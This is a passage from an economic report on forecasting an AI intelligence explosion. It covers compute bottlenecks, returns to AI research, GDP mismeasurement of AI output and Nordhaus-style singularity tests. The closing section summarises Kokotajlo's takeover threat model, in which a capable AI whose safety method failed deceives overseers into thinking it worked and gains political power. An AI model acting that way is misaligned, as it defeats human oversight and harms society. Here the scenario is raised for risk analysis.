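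More efficient software doesn't relieve this second kind of bottleneck. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also makes the largest models better, so an experiment comparable in size to those models takes the same share of the chips as before. Better judgement could relieve it. If AI researchers learned to predict a full-sized model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant, and much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks is over whether it would.

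The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute for most companies and years, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Companies also choose their staff and compute together, for reasons other than price.

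### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips for experiments, a million AI researchers may not be able to divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual equation handles this badly because it implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even when λ is below 1. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

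Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can absorb at a given time. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the robot factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. If the ceiling rises as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

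In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Evidence on r is therefore more useful for arguing against an explosion than for predicting one. But AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical knowledge and share records instantly, which might raise the ceiling a lot in one step, although copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes.

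Nobody has a good estimate of how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment would be cheap compared with what developers spend on research, and it would also show whether better coordination tools change the point at which adding agents stops helping.

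### Several loops at once

The supply of chips is fixed only for a while, because AI researchers can also design better chips and the output of an automated economy can pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) treat AI as one sector in a network of sectors whose innovations help one another.

A simple model shows why such links matter. AI researchers improve both software and chips, and their number is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If software and chips each have an idea production function with the same λ, progress accelerates when their two values of r add up to more than 1. With an r of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, neither would explode alone, but together they would. The r of about 5 for transistor density would be more than enough, which is why Solomonoff's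 loop looks so powerful in theory.

These wider loops have an easier condition to meet, but each cycle takes longer. A better chip design contributes nothing until the chips have been made and installed, and the factory may need new machines first. By Ord's reasoning, long cycles limit how fast the growth can become. An estimate of r below 1 for software would therefore be evidence against a sudden explosion, but a slower one, over years or decades, would still be quite possible.

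### What developers measure

AI developers have begun to report how much AI speeds up their own research. Tadepalli points out that each company publishes different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the most important ones for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

Suppose a company reports the share of research tasks that its AI agents complete without help. A rise in that share would be progress in what Tadepalli calls capability, but it would be much weaker evidence of faster research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the figure may not apply to the work they keep. Even if agents did half of all research instantly, research would be only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. Failed attempts also take time if someone has to find the mistakes.

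Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright (2026) tried to measure how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated. They sorted all of the company's model development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. This avoids the problem of measuring only selected tasks, but Anthropic published only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the data to estimate capability returns.

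Records of how much AI a developer's own researchers use would be more direct evidence about r. Tadepalli's estimate counts only people as research effort, on the reasonable assumption that AI contributed little in the years it covers. That assumption becomes less accurate as researchers hand more work to AI. Once AI labour is a large and fast-growing part of research effort, dividing progress by staff growth alone will overstate r, and an ordinary increase in effort could be mistaken for rising returns.

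### The parameter that matters most

The evidence suggests that the most important unknown for a software intelligence explosion is r for AI software with chips held fixed. The largest source of uncertainty about r is the rate of efficiency progress. The second most important unknown is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, because if it is below 1, even a high r would not be enough.

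No aggregate data series measures r directly. An estimate of r for the whole economy averages AI software with everything else people produce. Staff numbers and research budgets measure research effort but not its results. The price of a given level of AI performance is a closer measure, but in the data that Tadepalli cites it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. With the effects of cheaper chips and other causes removed, the fall due to better algorithms was only about threefold.

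The differences in r that matter are also small. With research effort growing 2.4-fold a year, an r of 0.93 corresponds to efficiency growth of 2.2-fold a year and an r of 1.07 to 2.5-fold. Developers could measure r much better than outsiders by running old and new software on the same chips and recording all the labour and compute that went into the improvements. Ord also proposes that they report how long each cycle of improvement takes.

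## National accounts: what current statistics record and miss

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that AI computing capacity in the United States rose 3.1-fold in both 2024 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. The country's real GDP grows by about 2 percent a year. If output were already proportional to compute, GDP would have roughly tripled in each of those years. Even if compute had caused all the actual growth, output would be proportional only to compute raised to a power of about 0.02.

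Growth accounting explains why the response is so small. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. Korinek and McKelvey put the rental value of all US AI compute at $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.3 and 0.7 percent of GDP. A 3.1-fold rise in compute is growth of about 114 percent in logarithmic terms, which suit changes this large. Multiplying that by the average share of 0.5 percent gives a contribution of about 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2025. This estimate assumes that users pay what an extra unit of compute adds to output, and leaves out any later benefit from research.

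The share is small today but could grow. In Restrepo's model of full automation, compute's share of income approaches 100 percent as compute outgrows human labour, and output becomes nearly proportional to compute. The table shows the accounting formula's results if compute grows by 30 percent a year.

| Compute's share of income | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 3 points |
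| 50% | 15 points |
| 90% | 27 points |

We can't use the formula to predict which row the economy will reach. The share of US business income paid to computers fell after 2000 even as computing power grew enormously, and the same could happen with AI. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes how two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, reached very different forecasts by putting different assumptions into the same accounting formula.

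### Building data centres

A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it and again when the company sells its services. Its construction adds the same amount to that year's GDP whether or not it ever runs a useful computation. The building boom is therefore evidence about what investors expect from AI, but it provides almost no information about the returns to compute.

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This raised investment in all computing infrastructure to about 1.5 percent of GDP, from an average of 0.7 percent from 2015 to 2022. No official series isolates AI, so Epoch AI, which published the estimate, extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributed all spending above it to AI.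 The estimate could be too high if companies also bought more ordinary computers, or too low if they cut back on them to pay for AI.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, found in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that above-trend spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. His figure is somewhat broader because it includes all communications equipment. He also found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

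Much of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures production within the country. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, traced this effect through the accounts for 2025. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters. American companies design most AI chips, but most of the factories that make the chips and assemble the servers are abroad, so the net boost to GDP was much smaller than the headline investment figures suggest.

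Furman estimated the overall effect with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. He assumed that imports supply 75 percent of the extra equipment and construction, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in domestic production. In the simulation, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. Adding the rise in share prices, which leads households to spend more, brings the effect to 0.6 percent. Both figures allow for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment, such as housing. In the companion project *What If*, Furman warns that this model tends to produce small responses and may understate them.

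Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI spending, after subtracting imports, contributed about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. This looks much larger than Furman's 0.3 percent because it is an annualised rate. Over one quarter it raises the level of GDP by only about 0.18 percent, whereas Furman's figure is the total effect since mid-2024. The underlying note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), also counts software and power plants, and it doesn't allow for other investment that higher interest rates discouraged. Its estimates vary a lot from quarter to quarter because imports surge in some quarters.

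### Running data centres

Once a data centre is running, its sales to consumers and foreigners enter GDP directly. Sales to American businesses do not, because statisticians subtract them from the buyer's output as inputs to avoid double counting. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI, GDP changes by the AI company's extra output minus any fall in the law firm's value added. GDP rises if the law firm produces more or uses less of another input, freeing it for use elsewhere.

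Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that services from the new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. This is consistent with compute contributing a few tenths of a percentage point to growth. However, GDP doesn't subtract depreciation. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a large part of the income they earn only pays for their replacements.

Companies also rent AI much more often than they own it. When a company buys a server, statisticians record an investment, but when it rents the same computing power through the cloud, they record a current expense. *Is Software Eating the World* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) explains how this shifts income in the accounts from the industries that use AI to the industry that supplies it. The shift roughly cancels out in the national total, but it makes productivity in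 AI-using industries look worse, which matters for anyone looking for AI's effects industry by industry.

### What productivity statistics show so far

Output per hour in the US business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). That was faster than the 1.5 percent rate from 2005 to 2022 but slower than the 3.3 percent rate during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

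Few economists attribute most of the productivity pickup to AI, although the timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. It notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

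Furman attributes slightly more to AI. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point in total (冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, July 2026). That is about 0.14 points a year if all of it came after ChatGPT's launch. In November he still called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

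The economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers a more pessimistic reading in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He contrasts headline labour productivity growth of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 with growth of only 0.2 percent over the year on a measure from the San Francisco Fed. He calls both labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed's measure is TFP adjusted for utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their people and machines, so the two figures can differ even when both are accurate. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* gives the components up to mid-2026 as annualised growth rates. The last column is their simple average.

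| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% | 2.0% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.1% |
| Utilisation | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.5% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.4% |

Output per hour grew by about 2 percent over these four quarters. More capital per worker and changes in the workforce accounted for nearly half of that, and the remaining 1.1 points are total factor productivity (TFP). Utilisation rose by more than TFP, so utilisation-adjusted TFP fell. New data centres can raise labour productivity without raising TFP, which is one reason economists can see a revival in labour productivity but not in technological progress in the same data.

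Adjusted TFP is a poor guide to a single year, though. It fell by about 1 percent in the first half of 2026, even though American firms had not lost technical knowledge. Economists do not observe utilisation directly and infer it mainly from changes in working hours, so errors in that estimate carry into adjusted TFP. Measured hours may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) suggests that official benchmarks miss some unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If so, actual hours are higher and productivity growth is lower than reported.

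New technology can also depress measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Firms spend time working out how to use the technology, and statisticians count those hours as input but don't count the resulting know-how as output. Furman thinks some firms are at this stage, most have not yet adopted AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent already get large gains. Productivity would be weak at first whether AI was going to produce a boom or was useless, so the early data can't distinguish between the two.

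Frey's own explanation is that people have to check what AI produces. He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support staff about 14 percent more productive, and a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer with AI. The trial suggests that checking can cancel out a gain, but it is weaker evidence that this still happens, because the programmers used tools from early 2025, which are far less capable than today's.

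If AI were already raising productivity noticeably, the gains should be largest in the industries most exposed to it. Soto and colleagues compared information, finance and business services, which are highly exposed, with less exposed industries. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, but it also did so before generative AI, and the trends have changed little since. These data are hard to reconcile with an economy-wide effect of several percentage points, but an effect of a few tenths of a point would be almost impossible to detect.

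### Nvidia's missing income

US statistics leave out most of the value that American companies create by designing AI chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example. Nvidia pays contractors in Asia $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company, which builds it into a server. An American data centre then buys the server for $50,000 per chip.

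Suppose a US company buys an imported server for $50,000, of which $30,000 is value that Nvidia added in the United States. Statisticians should record $50,000 of investment, $30,000 of exports and $50,000 of imports, which adds $30,000 to US GDP. But customs officials record no export, because the chip never crosses the US border on its way to the server maker. Nobody records an export of intellectual property either, because Nvidia sells a chip and not a licence. The investment and the imports cancel, so measured GDP does not change. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's margin out of its own GDP, so the $30,000 is missing from measured world output as well.

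Epoch AI uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a proxy for the missing value, and estimates that official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Adding that profit would roughly double Furman's estimate of what the building boom has contributed to growth. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at the same exponential rate, the error would approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. Under international guidelines, statisticians should already record these sales as exports, but the US Bureau of Economic Analysis lacks the data to do so.

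The income does appear in gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up wages, profits and taxes and in theory equals GDP. This makes the gap hard to overlook for long, although GDI has errors of its own. In early 2026, GDI was 0.9 percent below GDP, even though it includes Nvidia's profits.

According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs economists had already estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, and that official figures missed most of it. The $160 billion is about half a percent of GDP over nearly three years. Both corrections concern income from building AI, so even perfect corrections would measure how much companies pay for chips, not how much the chips help the rest of the economy to produce.

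### Quality-adjusted AI output

Korinek and McKelvey find that US AI output grew much faster when they count what AI produces instead of what people pay for it. They estimate that it grew by 2,290 percent in 2024, or about 24-fold, and by almost as much in 2025.

They start with spending on compute, which grew about 2.4-fold in 2024, and assume that developers use half of it to run models and half for training and research. To adjust the first half for quality, they track the lowest price per token among models with the same benchmark performance. That price fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94 percent, to about a sixteenth. Spending 2.4 times as much at that lower price buys about 39 times as much output. For training and research, they combine the growth in physical compute with a threefold yearly gain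 in the efficiency of training software, which gives about a ninefold increase. Averaging the two increases, weighted by spending, gives the 24-fold overall increase.

The calculation is a reasonable measure of how much more AI of a given quality a dollar buys, but a much less convincing measure of usefulness. Someone who needs one answer gains little from being able to buy 16, and Korinek and McKelvey accept that nobody knows how closely benchmark scores track economic value. They also assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly constant. If companies cut their margins to win customers, part of the price fall was a transfer to users rather than a gain in efficiency.

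Korinek and McKelvey also treat AI as if it were a separate country that sells its services to people and buys electricity and labour from them. This country's GDP was $251 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines, and had grown about 27-fold in real terms in a year. If the improvement in AI services passed fully into final goods and services, it would have added about 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present these figures as upper bounds, and don't claim that errors in measuring AI materially distort the headline numbers today.

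Earlier research supports that caution. Economists once suspected that official statistics wrongly showed a productivity slowdown because they missed the benefits of the internet. They found errors, but these were far too small to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey think AI may differ because it could replace labour, whereas better chips and free websites were useful only as far as people had time to use them.

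### Why real GDP is not a physical quantity

Trammell, of Epoch AI, points out that real GDP is a total of goods weighted by price, not a physical quantity that can be counted like tonnes of steel or arithmetic operations. When prices change very fast, the total depends heavily on which year's prices statisticians use.

In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, AI's contribution to GDP growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used. AI output was worth $102 billion in 2024 and rose about 27-fold in 2025 after adjusting for quality. At 2024 prices, the increase is worth $2.7 trillion, or about 9 percent of GDP. At 2025 prices, all of 2025's AI output is worth only $251 billion, and the increase is about 0.8 percent of GDP. The official US method takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about 5 percentage points of growth. Ordinary statistics without the quality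 adjustment would already include about half a point, which leaves close to the 4 extra points that Korinek and McKelvey report.

The choice of price weights can affect measured AI output as much as the choice of scale affects measured AI capability. The weights matter little for bread and cars, whose prices change slowly relative to each other.

New products create a further problem because they have no earlier price. Korinek and McKelvey's index includes a new top level of performance only from the month after it appears, so it captures later price falls at that level but not the benefit of the level becoming available. Official statistics have often been much slower to include new products. Korinek and McKelvey cite a finding that the US price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it took so long to include mobile phones. If AI's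 main benefit is doing things that were previously impossible, leaving out the benefit of new products could matter more than any error in tracking the price of existing models.

Free services are missing for a different reason. A free chatbot, for example, has no market price. Users may gain a great deal from it, but statisticians are not making a mistake by leaving that gain out. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, add that official data poorly capture changes in the quality of services and in how firms organise work.

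### Errors large enough to hide an acceleration

These errors are too small to hide output that was already proportional to compute. That would have required GDP to grow by about 200 percent a year, and adding the Nvidia gap and the 4-point upper bound to actual growth gives only about 6 or 7 percent. The errors also could not hide explosive growth of 30 percent a year across the economy, because people would notice the rate at which power stations, factories and houses were being built, even without statistics.

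The early stages would be much easier to miss. If true growth rose from 2 to 4 percent, an Nvidia gap of almost 2 percentage points could hide nearly all of the increase in GDP, although checking the income figures would reveal it. Poor adjustment for quality could hide the increase for longer, because no second set of official accounts records the missing value.

Korinek and McKelvey describe how such a hidden build-up could end suddenly. At present, AI companies mostly compete with one another, so prices fall almost as fast as output rises, and revenue grows far more slowly than capacity. If AI became a close substitute for workers, its price would depend more on wages and could stop falling so fast. Growth in capacity that had barely affected GDP would then start to raise it. This may not happen, because cheap AI could also push down wages, or other tasks could limit the value of the extra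 capacity.

A software intelligence explosion could be almost invisible in the national accounts at first. Statisticians value the research that a company does for itself mainly by what it costs. Suppose an AI developer kept the same staff and chips, but its AI systems began doubling the efficiency of its software every month. Its spending on wages, electricity and equipment would not change, so the recorded value of its research would not change either. GDP would reflect the improvement only once customers paid for better models or used them to produce more. William Nordhaus's proposed tests for an approaching acceleration also rely on economic data, so they have the same delay.

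## Tests for approaching acceleration in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, proposed tests for spotting an approaching growth explosion in ordinary economic data. He calls such an explosion a singularity and dates it to the point when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. He concluded that it was not near. The final version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and researchers at Stanford now repeat some of the tests every month.

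### How growth can accelerate without faster innovation

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software). Labour is fixed, people invest a constant share of output in new capital, and technical progress makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 1.25, so firms can replace workers with computers fairly easily.

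Because the elasticity is above 1, cheaper computing raises capital's share of income. As that share approaches 100 percent, labour no longer limits production, and the economy behaves like the simple Y = A × K model described earlier. Innovation still raises capital's productivity by a constant 10 percent a year, but the growth rate of capital now rises by the same proportion, so it doubles about every seven years. If investment adds 10 percent to the capital stock in one year, it adds 20 percent seven years later and 40 percent seven years after that.

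In Nordhaus's simulation, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though labour's share of income is shrinking towards zero. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were below 1, capital's share would fall and growth would not take off.

In models where AI improves AI, by contrast, acceleration comes from faster research. Nordhaus mentions this route but sets it aside, because it works only if research avoids diminishing returns and because productivity growth had not sped up. His tests therefore look for machines replacing workers in production, and would detect automated research only through its effects on the rest of the economy.

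### The seven tests

Six of the original tests concern production and one concerns demand. For the demand test, Nordhaus imagines an economy that makes only information and handicrafts, with productivity rising much faster in information. If people spend a growing share of their money on information as its price falls, overall growth rises towards the rate in that sector, but growth slows if they spend a growing share on handicrafts.

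Computers passed this test on a small scale. They made up about 2 percent of consumer spending in 2000, and their relative price fell by about 10 percent a year over the following decade. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share should have risen to 2.6 percent, which is almost exactly what happened. But a shift of that size adds only about 0.06 percentage points to consumption growth. Across all categories of consumer spending since 1929, by contrast, goods that became relatively more expensive tended to gain share.

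| Test | Sign of acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods with fast-falling prices | Shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
| Productivity | Grows ever faster | TFP grew 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, slowing slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
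| Capital prices relative to wages | Fall ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages | Grow ever faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

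Errors in price statistics affect the two positive tests least, because both compare values in current dollars. But both results could have causes other than computers replacing workers. Nordhaus counts everything except employees' pay as capital income, including rent on housing and the earnings of the self-employed, and he warns that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share of income. Information capital's share of all capital rose because of software, research and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012.

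Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital were below 1, so the model's central assumption was also doubtful. He noted that other singularity models are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

Nordhaus (2017) dropped capital prices and wages from his list of tests and added a direct test of the elasticity. He judged the elasticity too close to 1 for the data to show whether it was above or below. He also added a test for hidden progress. If information technology were improving much faster than official figures show, the industries that use it should have unexplained productivity gains. He found no broad gains of that kind. Two of the six production tests were still positive, but he now called them only weakly positive.

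### From the capital share to the year 2100

Nordhaus used his simulation to turn the positive results into dates. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The actual share was roughly 40 percent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80 percent in about 85 years, in 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the period used to measure the trend. The same method puts the date for information capital more than a century away.

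Nordhaus calls this kind of projection "primitive", and both the 80 percent threshold and the trend are open to question. The threshold comes from one simulation with one set of assumptions. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so capital's share is only 55 percent. Capital's share also rises by almost 4 points a year in that scenario, eight times as fast as in the trend that Nordhaus extended. At that speed it would go from 40 to 80 percent in about 11 years. Nordhaus's trend covers 2000 to 2013, before generative AI existed, so it can't show how quickly AI might replace labour.

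### Stanford's monthly tracker

Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and suggested that people keep running the tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) does this with 12 US indicators. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity, capital's share of income and information capital, but drops the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity growth, which are hard to estimate regularly.

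It also drops the capital-output ratio, because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. Companies may build data centres long before these raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each unit of capital should produce increasingly more, which would push it down. If this is right, the falling ratio that Nordhaus counted against a singularity was weak evidence either way.

The additions include energy use, real interest rates and a measure called the network-adjusted private capital share. This share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ends up as income from capital anywhere along the supply chain. When a company buys a server, some of the money pays the workers who assemble it and some pays the chip maker, which pays its own workers and suppliers. If capital's share for a product reached 100 percent, machines would make it from start to finish without paid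 labour. For electronics, that would come close to the loop in which chips and robots build more chips and robots.

For each indicator, Stanford's researchers fit a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They simulate the indicator's path after 2019 as if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 trend level. If the latest one-year average is higher than at least 95 percent of the simulated values, they call it strong evidence. Between 80 and 95 percent counts as mild evidence, and 20 percent or less counts as contradictory evidence.

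| Verdict on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |

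The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation" in these results. Of the 12 verdicts, only the one on interest rates has changed from an earlier version of the tracker, in which it was neutral.

Under the tracker's rules, an indicator that is merely fluctuating has a one-in-five chance of counting as mild or strong evidence. Six of the 12 indicators did count, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But indicators that were already rising are also more likely to count. The simulations hold the 2010 level flat, so a series can count as strong evidence just by continuing an old upward trend, which is how the researchers describe both of the strong results. They chose this rule deliberately because they regard a persistent trend as evidence in itself, but it means that a "strong" result does not show that AI has made an indicator rise faster.

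Overall, the results have changed little since Nordhaus wrote. Productivity still fails the test, despite the recent pickup in output per hour, and capital's share of income is still rising. The clearest reversal is in information equipment, whose share of business equipment was falling when Nordhaus wrote. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that share falling from 2000 to 2015 and then recovering to its level of the early 2000s. The recovery is consistent with an AI boom, but the previous peak came at the end of the dot-com boom, and no lasting acceleration followed.

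The tracker does not include the demand test, which may matter more now than it did in 2015. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, argues that for decades the elasticity of demand for computation has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy stayed roughly constant. AI prices are falling much faster than computer prices did, and it is unclear whether use will grow faster still. Compute's share of US GDP more than doubled in 2025, which could reflect elastic demand or a surge of investment ahead of demand. Quiggin thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged.

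### How much warning the tests give

Nordhaus wrote that the displacement of labour would "flash sufficient warning signals" to give people time to think about what kind of society should follow.

A simple example shows how much warning there might be. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of GDP, its output triples every year at constant prices, and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, about 0.6 in the second and about 1.8 in the third (slightly less after allowing for GDP growth).

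| Year | AI's share of GDP at the end of the year | Growth of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 7% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% |
| 6 | 39% | 38% |

Economic growth looks normal in the first two years, and the third could pass for a good year. Growth in the fourth year is hard to explain without AI, and two years later it exceeds 30 percent. The amount of warning depends on how fast the AI sector grows. The gap between the first year of economic growth above 5 percent and the first above 30 percent is three years if AI output doubles annually, two if it triples, and one if it grows tenfold.

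Capital's share of income would give little extra notice. If all of the AI sector's income goes to capital and capital earns 40 percent of income elsewhere, the overall share rises by 0.3 points in the second year, which is less than the trend Nordhaus measured. It rises by 1 point in the third year and by almost 3 in the fourth, when the growth figures are already remarkable. Stanford's one-year averages would delay the signal a little further. The lab says it tracks direct economic effects rather than "more leading, speculative indicators", which means accepting some delay in order to use data that are hard to dispute.

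Constant prices are the most important assumption in this example. If the price of AI fell by two thirds every time output tripled, the sector would stay at 0.1 percent of GDP indefinitely and add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. This is Quiggin's case of an elasticity of 1. Compute was worth about 0.7 percent of US GDP in 2025, close to the second row of the table, but that share alone doesn't show whether the third row comes next.

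More detailed data might show a change sooner. The Stanford lab also tracks employment at 25,000 firms, using records from the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0 percent a year. Workers of that age were only 7.4 percent of the sample, and the gap for all ages is small, so it barely shows up in the national totals. This could be an early sign of the substitution that Nordhaus's model requires. However, early indicators often have several possible causes, and Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work can explain a similar decline in junior hiring.

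### What a negative result rules out

Ordinary growth and productivity figures are good evidence that machines have not already replaced workers across most of the economy. They also limit how soon explosive growth could arrive by the route in the table. If growth is still below 3 percent, the economy can be no further along than the table's second year. Growth of 30 percent is then at least about four years away if AI output keeps tripling each year, or about two years away if it grows tenfold a year. These times could be shorter if AI output suddenly began to grow faster, for example because robots became able to do most physical work.

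The same figures are very weak evidence about whether an explosion will come later. Suppose someone thinks explosive growth has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 15 years, and that if it does, there is a one in ten chance that the data would already look unusual. Finding nothing unusual should then lower their estimate only to about 18 percent. It should fall much further only if they believe that signs of an explosion appear many years in advance, as in Nordhaus's simulation, where the share of capital climbs for decades.

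Negative results also don't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a software intelligence explosion might not move any of Stanford's 12 indicators at first. An estimate of the returns to research in AI software would be much more informative about that possibility than another year of data on the capital share.

### Decisive developments before growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could be the day a dangerous system is deployed, or a longer period in which people gradually lose influence. He argues that it may well come before world output accelerates.

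Faster economic growth and an AI system gaining political power would both be effects of better AI, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do a large share of human work more cheaply than people, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A single very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. If its developer's safety method had failed, the system might only need to persuade those in charge that the method had worked, rather than defeat anyone by force. Some respected people would probably already be saying that it had worked.

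Kokotajlo gives several other routes. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. AI designed to persuade people might damage public debate until societies could no longer agree on how to govern AI. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding up world economic growth.

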